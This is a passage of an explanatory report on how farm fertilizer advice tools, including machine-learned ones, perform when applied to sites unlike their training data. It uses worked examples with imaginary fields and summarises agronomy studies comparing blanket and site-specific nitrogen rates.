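# Distribution shift in AI decision support across different physical sites: evidence from blanket and site-specific farm advice

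## What goes wrong when one decision rule serves many different sites?

A decision-support tool is software that takes in information about a case and recommends what to do, such as how much fertilizer to spread on a field. Developers now build many of these tools by fitting a machine learning model to records of past cases and then applying it to new ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the past cases and the new ones. For tools that advise on physical decisions, it often arises because the developers have data from some sites and the users work at others, where soil, weather, prices and local practice differ.

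Agronomists faced this problem long before AI models existed. A government can run fertilizer trials on a few hundred or a few thousand fields, but it has to advise farmers on all the others too. Governments usually issued a blanket recommendation, meaning one rate or practice for a whole region or country. A site-specific recommendation is a rate or practice computed for one field from information about that field.

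### Advice as a policy

In research on learned decisions, a policy is a rule that turns information about a case into an action. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) represents a policy as a map from a unit's type to a treatment. A constant policy, such as a blanket recommendation, gives every unit the same treatment. The paper counts a tailored policy as an improvement only if it beats every constant policy on average. A tailored policy may abstain on some types, which then keep the baseline treatment, so a tool can be worth using without tailored advice for every field.

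Smartphone tools such as RiceAdvice and Nutrient Expert are policies in this sense because they take in details of a farm and return a fertilizer rate. Chivenge, Zingore and colleagues (2022) review such tools for Africa in *Progress in research on site-specific nutrient management for smallholder farmers*. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (Arya, Soale and Rekabdarkolaee, 2026) describes the same structure for maize in the American Midwest. The inputs include soil nitrate and a productivity class for the site, and the action is one of 16 combinations of nitrogen at planting and later in the season.

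### The response curve and the optimum rate

The response to an input is the extra yield it causes, compared with the same field without it. Plotted against the rate, yield typically climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Take an imaginary maize field, Field A, with the curve

yield = 2,000 + 24x − 0.08x²

where x is nitrogen in kilograms per hectare and yield is grain in kilograms per hectare. Without nitrogen the field gives 2,000 kg. The first kilogram of nitrogen adds almost 24 kg of grain, and because of the squared term each further kilogram adds a little less than the one before. The curve peaks at 150 kg of nitrogen and 3,800 kg of grain.

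A farmer who pays for the fertilizer should stop short of that peak. Sawyer, Nafziger and colleagues (2006), in *Concepts and Rationale for Regional Nitrogen Rate Guidelines for Corn*, define the economic optimum rate as the point where the last increment of nitrogen brings just enough extra grain to pay for itself. Suppose grain sells at $0.25 per kilogram and nitrogen costs $1 per kilogram, so that a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 4 kg of grain. The extra grain from one more kilogram of nitrogen is the slope of the curve, 24 − 0.16x. The optimum is where that slope equals 4:

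24 − 0.16x = 4, so x = 20 / 0.16 = 125 kg/ha.

Going on from 125 to 150 would add 50 kg of grain, worth $12.50, for $25 of nitrogen.

Field B has the same curve except that its first coefficient is 16 instead of 24. Setting 16 − 0.16x equal to 4 gives an optimum of 75 kg/ha. Both fields yield 2,000 kg without fertilizer, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at an unfertilized crop.

| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield of Field A (kg/ha) | Yield of Field B (kg/ha) |
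|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 75 | 3,350 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 3,600 | 2,800 |
| 125 | 3,750 | 2,750 |
| 150 | 3,800 | 2,600 |

Real optimum rates differ at least this much, in large part because soils supply different amounts of nitrogen. Sawyer and colleagues give the example of a maize crop that takes up 275 lb of nitrogen per acre (1 lb per acre is about 1.12 kg/ha). Organic matter, crop residues and rain provide 165 lb, and fertilizer has to supply the other 110 lb. The crop captures only about 60% of the fertilizer, so the farmer needs to apply about 180 lb. If organic matter breaks down a quarter more slowly, the farmer needs to apply 230 lb; if it breaks down a quarter faster, 125 lb is enough. The harvest is 200 bushels per acre in all three cases. The speed of breakdown is hard to predict because it varies between soils and, within one soil, from year to year.

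### How a region gets a single rate

The best-documented blanket rates come from trials in which researchers grow the crop at several nitrogen rates side by side. *The MRTN approach to making nitrogen rate recommendations* (Nafziger, Sawyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that seven US Corn Belt states use. Agronomists fit a yield response curve to each trial, then convert it to net return by multiplying the extra yield by the grain price and subtracting the cost of the nitrogen. They average the net return curves over all trials in the region and recommend the rate at the peak. If Fields A and B were the whole region, the averaged curve would peak at 100 kg/ha, 25 kg/ha too little for one field and 25 kg/ha too much for the other.

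For maize after soybean in central Illinois, the official rate is 181 lb per acre, calculated from 284 trials at the agronomists' standard price ratio. The optimum rates in individual trials ranged from 42 to 276 lb, with 78 above the official rate and 206 below it. The official rate exceeds the average optimum of 168 lb because the few trials with a very large response weigh heavily in the average return. The official rate also depends on which trials are in the database. In southern Illinois, it rose from 171 lb in 2015 to 200 lb by 2021 as new trials replaced old ones, and data from 2018 alone changed it by more than 10 lb.

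None of this proves that anyone could have advised those 284 fields better. Some of the spread comes from the season's weather, which nobody knows when the fertilizer goes on, and Nafziger and colleagues chose an average because the response of an individual field is so hard to predict. Arya and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with 49 trials at 31 sites in eight states. Letting the nitrogen choice vary by site did not raise yields in their tests, even though the most common choice in a state covered only 33% to 57% of the blocks of land there. When they built their rules from some blocks of each trial and tested them on the block left out, the site-level rule and the single global choice both yielded about 211.8 bushels an acre. The site-level rule did use less nitrogen, 192 lb against 250 lb.

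Many blanket rates have a thinner basis than the one in Illinois. Chivenge and colleagues write that the scientific grounds for such rates in sub-Saharan Africa are often poorly documented. Some reports suggest that officials extended the response of particular varieties at particular places to other places and even other crops, with or without further trials. Kumwenda and Benson (1999) report in *Agronomic results of the 1676 on-farm maize fertiliser verification trial sites* that Malawi had one rate for maize throughout the country, 96 kg of nitrogen and 40 kg of phosphate per hectare, regardless of soil, climate or the farmer's circumstances. In the 1995/96 season, researchers there set out some 2,000 trials on farms to replace it. Benson (1997), in *A geographical and economic analysis of past nitrogen response trial results*, meanwhile analysed 500 older trials from close to 300 sites,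 so the country already had more than two decades of evidence on how maize responded in different places.

Such evidence is harder to interpret than the number of trials suggests. Nziguheba, van Heerwaarden and Vanlauwe (2021) point out in *Quantifying the prevalence of (non)-response to fertilizers in sub-Saharan Africa* that on-farm trials in Africa generally do not repeat a treatment at the same site. With one plot per treatment, a weak response may be due to a soil like Field B's or to pests that got into one plot. Malawi's 2,000 trials did not repeat treatments at the same site either.

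### Recommendation domains

A recommendation domain is a group of farmers whose circumstances are similar enough that the same advice suits all of them. The term comes from a 1976 manual by CIMMYT, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico. Giving advice by domain is a compromise between one rate for everybody and one rate per field. Harrington and Tripp (1984) set out this approach in a CIMMYT working paper, *Recommendation Domains*. They considered separate advice for each farmer too expensive and a single recommendation "inappropriate for many farmers".

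A domain is a group of farmers rather than an area of land, so neighbors can belong to different domains. Sometimes the domains do differ by soil. In one part of southern Veracruz, farmers on the river flood plain grew maize in the dry season, while their neighbors on sandy, acid soil grew it in the wet season and had different problems with drought, pests and fertility. In a highland barley area elsewhere in Mexico, soils ranged from clay loam to sandy loam, but the farmers' practices and problems hardly differed, so there was no reason to divide them by soil type. In Zimbabwe, the division was between farmers who owned oxen and farmers who had to rent them and therefore planted late.

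Two farmers whose fields respond identically to fertilizer can still need different recommendations. Harrington and Tripp mention sharecroppers, who gain less from fertilizer than owners because part of the crop goes to the landlord. If a sharecropper on Field A keeps half the grain and pays for all the nitrogen, a kilogram of nitrogen costs the equivalent of 8 kg of grain instead of 4, and the optimal nitrogen rate falls from 125 to 100 kg/ha.

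Defining a domain is circular, as Harrington and Tripp acknowledge. A domain is a group of farmers who should get the same recommendation, yet researchers have to draw its boundary before they know what the recommendation is. The two economists therefore treated boundaries as guesses to be revised. Researchers start from a checklist of circumstances such as altitude, slope, farm size and access to credit, strike out those that make no difference to practice, and run trials in the groups defined by the rest. They pool the results within each domain. If a treatment keeps doing better at some sites than at others because of something lasting, such as an overlooked soil difference, they split the domain. If two domains give the same results, they consider merging them. Because of cost, Harrington and Tripp wanted domains as large as possible, provided that farmers in them would still be likely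 to adopt the advice, and they accepted that a few farmers would fit none.

### Covariate shift, response shift and lack of overlap

A learned tool also has to group sites, but it does so within a fitted model. Suppose Field B responds weakly to fertilizer because its soil is acid. This is plausible, since Chivenge and colleagues note that some acid soils need lime before fertilizer pays. Acidity is then an effect modifier, a site condition that changes the size of the response. What goes wrong at a new site depends on what the training data contain about acidity.

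Suppose the developers measured acidity, and nine in ten of their fields were like A and one in ten like B. The tool is then used in a district with the opposite mix. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of site conditions changes but the response under given conditions stays the same. The best single rate is 120 kg/ha in the first district and 80 in the second, so a blanket rate chosen for the first suits the second poorly. A rule that advises 75 on acid fields and 125 on the others remains correct, although the developers had few acid fields from which to estimate the 75.

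If nobody measured acidity, the records of the two fields are identical, and a tool trained in a district of A-type fields will advise 125 kg/ha for both. This is response shift, which machine-learning papers usually call concept shift. It occurs when the response differs between sites that look alike in the recorded data. More records of the same kind from that district would not help, because they would also leave out acidity.

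Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute much of the trouble with models in new places to hidden variables. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a hidden variable has a different average in each, so a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. Pooled farm records could mislead in the same way. If farmers on poor land apply more nitrogen, nitrogen may appear to reduce yields. The problem is probably common in farm data, which mostly come as tables. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the relationship between inputs and outcome often shifts in tabular data because variables are missing, whereas in image recognition the shift is more often in the inputs.

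Finally, suppose the developers did measure acidity, but every field in their trials was close to neutral. An acid field then lacks overlap with the training data, meaning that its conditions do not occur there. The data are compatible with a coefficient of 16, 24 or some other value for that field, but the model will still produce a rate. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove more generally that the response implied by the training data is mathematically arbitrary outside the range of the training conditions, so the usual measure of response shift has no definite value there. Their own measure avoids this problem by comparing each new condition mainly with the nearest training conditions, but it needs outcomes from the new site, which are not available before the first harvest.

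Textbooks do not always separate these cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them, which is arguably also a lack of overlap. These cases also occur together at real sites. Reddy and colleagues show that a change in one hidden variable can alter both the mix of recorded conditions and the response to them.

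### Why wrong advice can go unnoticed

A silent failure is wrong advice that comes with no error message, low confidence score or other visible sign. Field B yields 2,750 kg of grain at both the mistaken nitrogen rate of 125 kg/ha and its proper rate of 75, so the farmer can't tell from the harvest that 50 kg of the nitrogen they paid for added nothing. Too little nitrogen does reduce the harvest, since Field A yields 3,350 kg at 75 kg/ha instead of 3,750, but a farmer could easily blame a loss of that size on a dry month.

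Farming is prone to this kind of failure partly because feedback is slow. In Arya and colleagues' setup, the yields from all fields arrive together after the growing season, too late to inform any choice made that year. A farmer who follows a tool for ten years has ten harvests to judge it by, each grown in different weather.

The deeper obstacle is that farmers never see what the same field would have yielded at a different rate. Statisticians describe each field as having several potential outcomes, one for every rate the farmer might apply, but only one of them happens. Researchers can calculate how far a recommendation fell short in a trial because they grew the crop at many rates in the same block of land. An ordinary farmer spreads one rate over the whole field and has no comparison for the harvest, unless a strip stays on the old practice as a check plot.

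## How is a fertilizer recommendation for one field computed, and where do errors enter?

A site-specific rate depends on how much extra yield fertilizer would bring on one field in the coming season, which nobody can observe before applying it. Any method of computing a rate therefore has to estimate the response from a crop grown without nitrogen, a soil sample, a farmer's answers to questions, or trials on other farms, each of which introduces its own errors.

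### Filling the gap to a target yield

Site-specific nutrient management uses the crop to measure the nutrients the soil can supply. *What's the Next Move for Site-Specific Nutrient Management Research in SSA?* (African Plant Nutrition Institute, 2022) traces the method to rice research in the 1990s and describes it as plant-based and specific to the field and season. *Validation of the QUEFTS model* (Jamada, 2019) defines the fertilizer requirement as the amount of a nutrient the crop needs for a target yield, minus the amount the soil provides.

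The soil's contribution is estimated from a nutrient omission trial, which Breure (2022) describes in *Models for predicting nutrient availability in soils from sub-Saharan Africa*. One plot receives every nutrient that might be in short supply, and each of the other plots receives all but one. If nothing else limits growth, the crop on the plot without added nitrogen takes up all the nitrogen the soil can supply in a season. Researchers measure that uptake in the harvested plants.

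Suppose a maize crop needs 20 kg of nitrogen for each tonne of grain, and the target is 5 tonnes per hectare. The crop then needs 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare. If the crop on the omission plot took up 60 kg/ha, the gap is 40 kg/ha. The rate to apply is the gap divided by the recovery fraction, which is the share of the fertilizer nitrogen that the crop takes up. With a recovery fraction of 0.5, the rate is 80 kg/ha.

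Dividing by the recovery fraction magnifies any error in the estimate of the soil's supply. If weeds or drought stunted the omission plot and its crop took up 50 kg instead of 60, the recommended rate rises from 80 to 100 kg/ha. *Modelling and mapping maize yields and making fertilizer recommendations* (Takoutsing, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard recovery fraction of 0.5 for nitrogen and potassium but only 0.1 for phosphorus, so an error of 1 kg in the soil's phosphorus supply changes the recommended rate by 10 kg.

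The target yield is a separate source of error because someone has to choose it before the subtraction starts. Takoutsing and colleagues chose 5 tonnes for a whole region of Cameroon. Farmers there who used improved seed and good practices averaged that much, and government advisers aimed for it too. The researchers doubted that one target for all locations was efficient. Geodatics, the Kenyan project that Jamada studied, started with a target from a crop simulation for the agro-ecological zone, then adjusted it for satellite measurements of plant growth and for the farmer's own rating of the soil as good, average or bad.

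A poor yield target can lead to a poor recommendation, as Fields A and B from the previous section show. They yield the same without nitrogen, so with a target of 3,600 kg the subtraction gives both the same rate. Field A reaches the target at 100 kg/ha, but Field B never yields more than 2,800 kg, however much nitrogen it gets. An omission trial can prevent this error if the agronomist uses the yield of the fully fertilized plot to set the target. Even with a realistic target, the recommended rate may not be profitable, because the subtraction doesn't include prices.

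Omission trials identify large deficiencies. On 30 farms in western Kenya, Jamada found that leaving out nitrogen reduced maize yields by 38% and leaving out phosphorus reduced them by 32%, while leaving out potassium and sulfur made little difference on some farms. But a trial takes a season and several plots, which is too much work for every field that needs advice. Two well-known tools use quicker methods instead.

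### Three nutrients at once: the QUEFTS model

QUEFTS, short for Quantitative Evaluation of the Fertility of Tropical Soils, is a model from 1990 that estimates the soil's supply of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium from laboratory measurements. The inputs are the soil's pH, its organic carbon (C, in g/kg), the phosphorus that a standard extraction called the Olsen test releases (P, in mg/kg) and the exchangeable potassium (K, in mmol/kg). Breure gives the formulas, whose results are in kilograms per hectare:

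nitrogen supply = 0.25 (pH − 3) × 6.8 C

phosphorus supply = [1 − 0.5 (pH − 6)²] × 0.35 C + 0.5 P

potassium supply = 0.625 (3.4 − 0.4 pH) × 400 K / (2 + 0.9 C)

The table shows the three nutrient supplies for an example field with a pH of 6, 15 g/kg of organic carbon, 6 mg/kg of Olsen phosphorus and 3 mmol/kg of potassium. It also shows the limits Takoutsing and colleagues used for how much maize a crop can produce from each kilogram of a nutrient it takes up.

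| Nutrient | Soil supply (kg/ha) | Maize per kg taken up (kg) | Possible yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 76.5 | 30–70 | 2,300–5,400 |
| Phosphorus | 8.3 | 200–600 | 1,650–4,950 |
| Potassium | 48.4 | 30–120 | 1,450–5,800 |

The ranges are wide because a crop can produce the same yield with different amounts of a nutrient. A crop that is short of nitrogen makes up to 70 kg of maize from each kilogram of it, while a crop that has plenty of nitrogen but too little of something else stores the surplus and makes as little as 30 kg.

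QUEFTS narrows the ranges by considering the nutrients in pairs. A plant that lacks phosphorus can't use all the available nitrogen, so the model first reduces its estimate of each nutrient's uptake according to the supply of the other two. It then estimates a yield for every ordered pair (nitrogen given phosphorus, phosphorus given nitrogen and so on) and averages the six results. To get a recommendation, the user runs the calculation backwards from a target yield to find the fertilizer rates that would reach it. The main advantage over three separate subtractions is that the model predicts little extra grain from extra nitrogen on a field that is very short of phosphorus.

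The coefficients, which come from maize trials in Kenya and Suriname, are a weak point. Jamada recounts that when researchers compared the original model with other maize trials in Kenya, its predicted nutrient supplies correlated poorly with the measured uptake, so they recalibrated it. The model also accounts only for the three nutrients, so, as Breure points out, its yield estimates hold only where water, pests, soil depth and other nutrients such as zinc don't limit the crop.

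Errors also enter through the soil data. Takoutsing and colleagues collected soil from 640 plots in the Western Highlands of Cameroon, sent a tenth of the samples for conventional laboratory analysis and estimated the rest from infrared spectra. They used these data to map the four inputs across the region, then ran QUEFTS 500 times at each location, drawing soil values from within the range of likely error. Errors in organic carbon accounted for 97% of the variance in the nitrogen advice. Errors in pH accounted for 82% of the variance in the potassium advice, and errors in the Olsen test for 55% in the phosphorus advice.

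The typical error of the organic carbon map was 5.6 g/kg. In the formulas, an error of that size changes the estimated nitrogen supply by 21 kg/ha at the samples' average pH of 5.2. With a recovery fraction of 0.5, this changes the fertilizer rate by 42 kg/ha.

Such errors also bias the predicted yield. When Takoutsing and colleagues ran the model once with their best estimate of each soil property, the mean predicted yield without fertilizer was 3.26 tonnes per hectare. When they averaged the 500 runs, it was 2.64. In QUEFTS, yield rises steeply with nutrient supply on poor soil and slowly on rich soil, so an underestimate of the supply lowers the prediction by more than an equal overestimate raises it. Entering only the best estimates therefore tends to give too high a predicted yield.

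ISRIC, a soil information institute in the Netherlands, already offers the public an online tool that recommends fertilizer by comparing the crop's nutrient demand with a supply calculated from soil maps. According to ISRIC, the version for single fields bases its recommendation entirely on mapped conditions until the user enters details of the actual field.

Jamada also compared QUEFTS predictions with 2018 harvests on Kenyan farms. Fertilized plots yielded an average of 4.9 tonnes per hectare, against a prediction of 4.0, and unfertilized plots yielded 3.0, against a prediction of 2.5. The average response to fertilizer was therefore 1.9 tonnes per hectare, compared with a predicted 1.5. The typical error for a single plot was 1.7 tonnes per hectare, almost as large as the average response. Part of that error probably cancels when the unfertilized yield is subtracted from the fertilized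 yield on the same farm, so the predicted responses may be more accurate than the yield errors suggest. Jamada judged the yield predictions good, but errors of that size could easily lead to bad advice for a particular farm.

### Questions instead of measurements: Nutrient Expert

Nutrient Expert, a smartphone and computer tool, recommends a fertilizer rate without a soil sample or a trial on the farm. According to Jamada, the user answers simple questions about the site and the farmer's practices, and the tool immediately returns a rate based on decision rules that agronomists derived from omission trials. TAMASA's *Nutrient Management*, a page from a maize agronomy project in Africa, reports that 700 such trials on farms in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania in 2015 and 2016 provided the data for the versions used there.

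The measurements come from other farms, and the farmer's answers are used to match the new farm to them. These answers are useful because farmers know things that a soil map leaves out. Many smallholders put their manure, ash and kitchen waste on the fields near the house, and over the years the outer fields become poorer. Jamada cites research in which accounting for past manure use lowered the estimated need for phosphorus and potassium and reduced the risk of a poor response.

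The weakness is that farms with the same answers get the same advice. For example, a rule might assign a nitrogen supply of 60 kg/ha to every field whose owner gives a certain set of answers, when the true supply on such fields ranges from 40 to 80. With a recovery fraction of 0.5, the advice will be up to 40 kg/ha too high or too low, and more accurate answers from the farmer won't reduce this error. If the rule comes from a district where such fields usually supply 60 kg/ha, and the tool moves to one where they usually supply 40, it will advise too little nitrogen on most of them. This is response shift, as described in the previous section.

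### Soil-test calibration

Soil testing is the older way to tailor a fertilizer rate to a field. A farmer or adviser takes soil from several spots in the field, mixes it into a composite sample and sends it to a laboratory. The laboratory treats the soil with a chemical that releases roughly the amount of the nutrient that plants can use, and reports the concentration.

A soil test value means little until researchers calibrate it against yields. Breure explains that they do this by running omission trials on many soils. At each site, they calculate relative yield by dividing the yield without the nutrient by the yield of the fully fertilized plot. A site that gives 3 tonnes without phosphorus and 4 tonnes with it has a relative yield of 75%. Relative yield rises with the soil test value, then levels off near 100%. The test value where it levels off is the critical value, above which more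 of the nutrient brings no extra yield. Advisers divide the values below it into classes such as low and medium, and recommend more fertilizer for the lower classes. Takoutsing and colleagues use a critical value of 10 mg/kg for Olsen phosphorus under maize, and more than 60% of their Cameroonian samples fell below it.

A calibration holds for the crop, soils and laboratory method used to develop it. Critical values vary with soil texture, pH and the chemical used to extract the nutrient. Breure lists five common extractants for zinc and copper alone. Results from two extractants may correlate well on one type of soil and differently on another, so an adviser can't simply convert a critical value from one to the other. Siatwiinda, Ros and colleagues (2024), in *Options to reduce ranges in critical soil nutrient levels*, reviewed published critical values and found that they varied about as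 widely as the medium fertility class itself. A field in that class could therefore be deficient by one experiment's critical value and well supplied by another's. Differences in method explain much of this variation, and Siatwiinda and colleagues calculate that standard methods could cut the uncertainty by more than half.

A soil test also deals with one nutrient at a time. A crop on soil that tests low in phosphorus may not respond to phosphorus fertilizer if it is even shorter of nitrogen. Agronomists turned to models such as QUEFTS partly to solve this problem.

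Even a perfect calibration needs an accurate soil value for the field, and fields are uneven. GRDC's *Soil sampling and variability*, from Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation, reminds growers that a soil test is an average over many spots with a range of uncertainty around it. Schut and Giller (2020), in *Soil-based, field-specific fertilizer recommendations are a pipe-dream*, worked out what that uncertainty does to the advice. They combined the errors from taking the sample with those from analyzing it, both within one laboratory and between laboratories, and used what they considered conservative estimates. For a single composite sample, the 90% intervals for the advised rates were:

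| Nutrient | 90% interval for the advised rate (kg/ha) |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 86–186 |
| Phosphorus | 0–58 |
| Potassium | 38–114 |

The upper end of the nitrogen interval is more than twice the lower end. One sample is not enough to tell whether the field needs any phosphorus. Schut and Giller conclude that the many laboratories and apps that offer field-specific advice seem to promise more accuracy than soil analysis can deliver.

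Their result applies to one composite sample, and taking more samples would narrow the intervals but cost more. The result also doesn't show that a blanket rate is better, because a blanket rate ignores the soil's nutrient supply. Rates based on rough classes can also be wrong. The UK's official fertilizer guide, RB209, sets nitrogen rates by fixed soil and rainfall classes. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on six commercial wheat fields in England for which the guide recommended between 190 and 210 kg/ha. The measured optimum rates ranged from 10 to 322 kg/ha.

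### Machine learning

With machine learning, the developer trains a model on past trials to predict yield from the fertilizer rate and the site, instead of writing formulas for soil supply or recovery. The developer then uses the model to predict yield at different rates on a new field.

A group of researchers built a pipeline of this kind for wheat in Ethiopia, from 6,585 trial records that other scientists had collected at 179 locations between 1986 and 2017. It works as follows:

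1. For each record, divide the yield by the yield of the control plot at the same location.
2. Look up the conditions at the location: soil carbon, pH, texture and a measure of how well the soil holds nutrients, all from a soil map with a 250-meter grid; elevation and position in the landscape; and monthly rainfall, temperature and sunshine for the first four months of the season.
3. Fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. The researchers made separate models for nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and sulfur.
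4. For a given place and year, hold all the conditions fixed, change only the fertilizer rate and record the predicted yield at each rate. The results form a response curve for that place.
5. Recommend the rate at the top of the curve.

The researchers fitted the forests to 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%. The models explained between 43% and 78% of the variation, with the best results for nitrogen and phosphorus and the worst for potassium. That is a respectable score for data from three decades of trials by different institutions. But each location had an average of 37 records, and the method as described doesn't keep records from the same location together when splitting the data. A test record would then usually share its location and soil values with some of the training records. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the models would predict for a farm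 far from all 179 locations.

The soil map's coarse resolution is another source of error. One cell of a 250-meter grid covers about 6 hectares, which can hold several smallholdings, and the model uses the same soil values for all of them. If one farmer has manured a field for twenty years and the neighbor hasn't, both will still get the same recommendation.

Some of the predicted curves had shapes that agronomists would not expect from fertilizer trials, which the researchers attributed to irregularities in the data. The last step also ignores prices, so on Field A it would give 150 kg/ha instead of the most profitable rate, 125 kg/ha. Most other pipelines subtract the cost of the fertilizer before finding the maximum.

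The recommendation also depends on the season's rainfall, which the farmer can't know in advance. For one district in 2018, the researchers calculated that the model's nitrogen rates would yield about 263 kg/ha more on average than the blanket rate of 100 kg/ha. They already had the 2018 weather records, and both yields were predictions. They compared measured yields only later, in field validation.

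### Good yield predictions, bad advice

Developers usually choose the model that predicts yield best. But a fertilizer rate depends on the slope of the response curve, and a model can predict yields almost correctly and still get the slope wrong. Two imaginary models of Field A, at the same prices as before, illustrate this.

| | Yield at 80 kg/ha of nitrogen | Yield at 100 kg/ha | Yield at 120 kg/ha | Optimum rate (kg/ha) |
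|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 3,408 | 3,600 | 3,728 | 125 |
| Model 1 | 3,908 | 4,100 | 4,228 | 125 |
| Model 2 | 3,488 | 3,600 | 3,648 | 100 |

Model 2 predicts yield much more accurately than Model 1, with errors of at most 80 kg in this range, but its advice is 25 kg/ha too low, while Model 1 gives perfect advice despite overestimating every yield by 500 kg. The farming case study in *automodel* (2026), a paper on automated model building, avoids part of this problem by removing vertical shifts between curves and using only their shape. The Ethiopian researchers divide by the control yield for a similar reason.

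Learned models easily end up like Model 2. Training rewards accurate yield predictions, but much of the difference in yield between places has nothing to do with this year's fertilizer. A model that learns which soils are good or bad can therefore score well even if it estimates the effect of nitrogen poorly. It can also confuse the effects of soil and nitrogen, as in the earlier case of farmers who apply more nitrogen on poor land. Aarhus University mentions the reverse, where a fertilizer treatment happens to fall on better soil.

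*Causal forest approach for site-specific input management via on-farm precision experimentation* (Mieno, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) used simulated fields to compare a causal forest, which estimates directly how much yield changes when the nitrogen rate changes, with three kinds of model that predict yield. The true optimum nitrogen rate was known because the researchers wrote the response curves for the fields. The causal forest came closer to that optimum in every scenario, and models that predicted yield accurately did not always estimate the optimum rate accurately. Real fields are messier than simulated ones, so the size of the causal forest's advantage may differ there, but accurate yield prediction still doesn't guarantee an accurate optimum rate. Researchers have since used causal forests on maize trials in Ghana.

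Data from England show how sensitive the slope is to errors in predicted yield. Wang and colleagues used TabPFN, a model already trained on artificial tables of data, to predict wheat yields in a long-running experiment at Rothamsted. For each of 53 seasons, they gave the model data from the other 52 and had it predict the yield at 0, 144 and 288 kg/ha of nitrogen. They then drew a curve through the three points and took the most profitable rate from it. The spread of the errors was 0.60 tonnes per hectare without nitrogen and 1.49 tonnes at the highest rate, so the predictions were worst toward the end of the curve where the optimum usually lies. An error of 0.6 tonnes in the difference between the yields at 144 and 288 kg/ha changes the average slope between them by about 4 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, which equals the full price of the nitrogen on Field A.

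Wang and colleagues then tried to improve the advice. They measured the loss as the grain a farmer gives up by not using the rate that turned out to be best. Extra data, larger models and more cautious predictions reduced the loss by 6% at most. Pulling each predicted curve toward the long-run average and then adjusting the rate reduced the median loss by 24%, from 0.080 to 0.061 tonnes per hectare, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. In most seasons there was little room for improvement, but in 2002 and 2022 the loss from the original advice was 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare.

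If yield accuracy can't identify the best model, the choice of model is another source of error. Tanaka, Heuvelink and colleagues measured how large this error can be in one winter wheat experiment in Gifu, Japan (*Can machine learning models provide accurate fertilizer recommendations?*, 2024). The farm applied different rates of two fertilizers, one at sowing and one in spring, and a combine harvester recorded the yield, which gave yield data for 970 squares of 5 by 5 meters. The researchers also mapped eight soil properties by interpolating from 52 samples. They fitted four common algorithms (random forest, XGBoost, support vector regression and a neural network) with each of the 255 possible combinations of soil properties, which produced 1,020 models of the same harvest.

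They then computed the most profitable rates for every square according to each model. The standard deviation of these rates was between 13% and 32% of their mean, depending on the square and the fertilizer. For the fertilizer at sowing, the random forests gave average rates from 270 to 427 kg/ha across the field, and the neural networks from 348 to 538. (These are weights of a product that is a quarter nitrogen.) In some places the models' rates fell into two groups, one near the lowest rate in the experiment and one near the highest. Averaging them would give a rate in the middle that is close to the result of few of the models.

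The random forests predicted yield best, and their advice changed least with the choice of soil properties. Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless decline to call them the best source of advice, because nobody can observe the true optimum for a real 5-meter square, and stable advice can still be wrong. The experiment covered one farm and one season, and the researchers expect the models to agree more with more data. With the available data, the predicted profit from tailoring the rates ranged from $150 to $660 per hectare for the same field and prices.

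## Does site-specific advice beat blanket advice in the field?

The errors described in the previous section matter to a farmer only if they make the tailored rate worse than the rate it would replace. Researchers test this by growing the same crop under both rates and comparing the harvests. Reported average yield gains range from 25% for wheat in Ethiopia to nothing for maize and soybeans in Michigan. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each team compared the tailored rate with and who looked after the crop.

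### Gains over farmers' usual practice

*Co-benefits of nutrient management tailored to smallholder agriculture* (Chivenge, Saito and colleagues, 2021) pooled 61 publications from 11 countries on rice, wheat and maize. In each trial, one plot received fertilizer according to site-specific nutrient management, and another in the same field received what local farmers usually apply. The tailored plots yielded 12% more on average with 10% less nitrogen. The value of the grain minus the cost of the fertilizer was 15% higher, a gain of about $140 per hectare. That figure leaves out the labor for extra applications and the cost of producing the advice. Most of the trials took place on farms, but researchers managed the plots.

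These gains are over farmers' own practice, and Chivenge and colleagues excluded trials that compared tailored advice with a blanket recommendation instead. Farmers often apply something quite different from the official rate, and if most of them apply too little or too much, a good blanket rate would also help them.

Fields A and B from the first section illustrate the possible gain. Their tailored nitrogen rates are 125 and 75 kg/ha, and the best single rate for both is 100 kg/ha. Profit in the table is the value of the grain minus the cost of the nitrogen, averaged over both fields.

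| Nitrogen that farmers now use on both fields (kg/ha) | Profit now ($/ha) | Gain from the tailored rates ($/ha) | Gain from a blanket rate of 100 kg/ha ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 602.00 | 110.50 | 98.00 |
| 100 | 700.00 | 12.50 | 0 |
| 150 | 650.00 | 62.50 | 50.00 |

If farmers now use 30 kg/ha, the tailored rates earn them an extra $110.50, but $98 of that would also come from advising everyone to use 100 kg/ha. Only the remaining $12.50 comes from giving the two fields different rates.

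The trials in the meta-analysis probably contain a similar mixture. Wheat farmers applied an average of 16 kg/ha of potassium, while the tailored plots received 53. Wheat also had the largest relative gain in yield, from 4.3 to 5.0 tonnes per hectare. If most of those farms were short of potassium, a blanket recommendation to apply more could have brought some of the gain. Across the three crops, the tailored plots also received their nitrogen in more portions, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.8, and farmers can add portions without tailoring the total.

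### Machine-learned rates on 277 Ethiopian wheat fields

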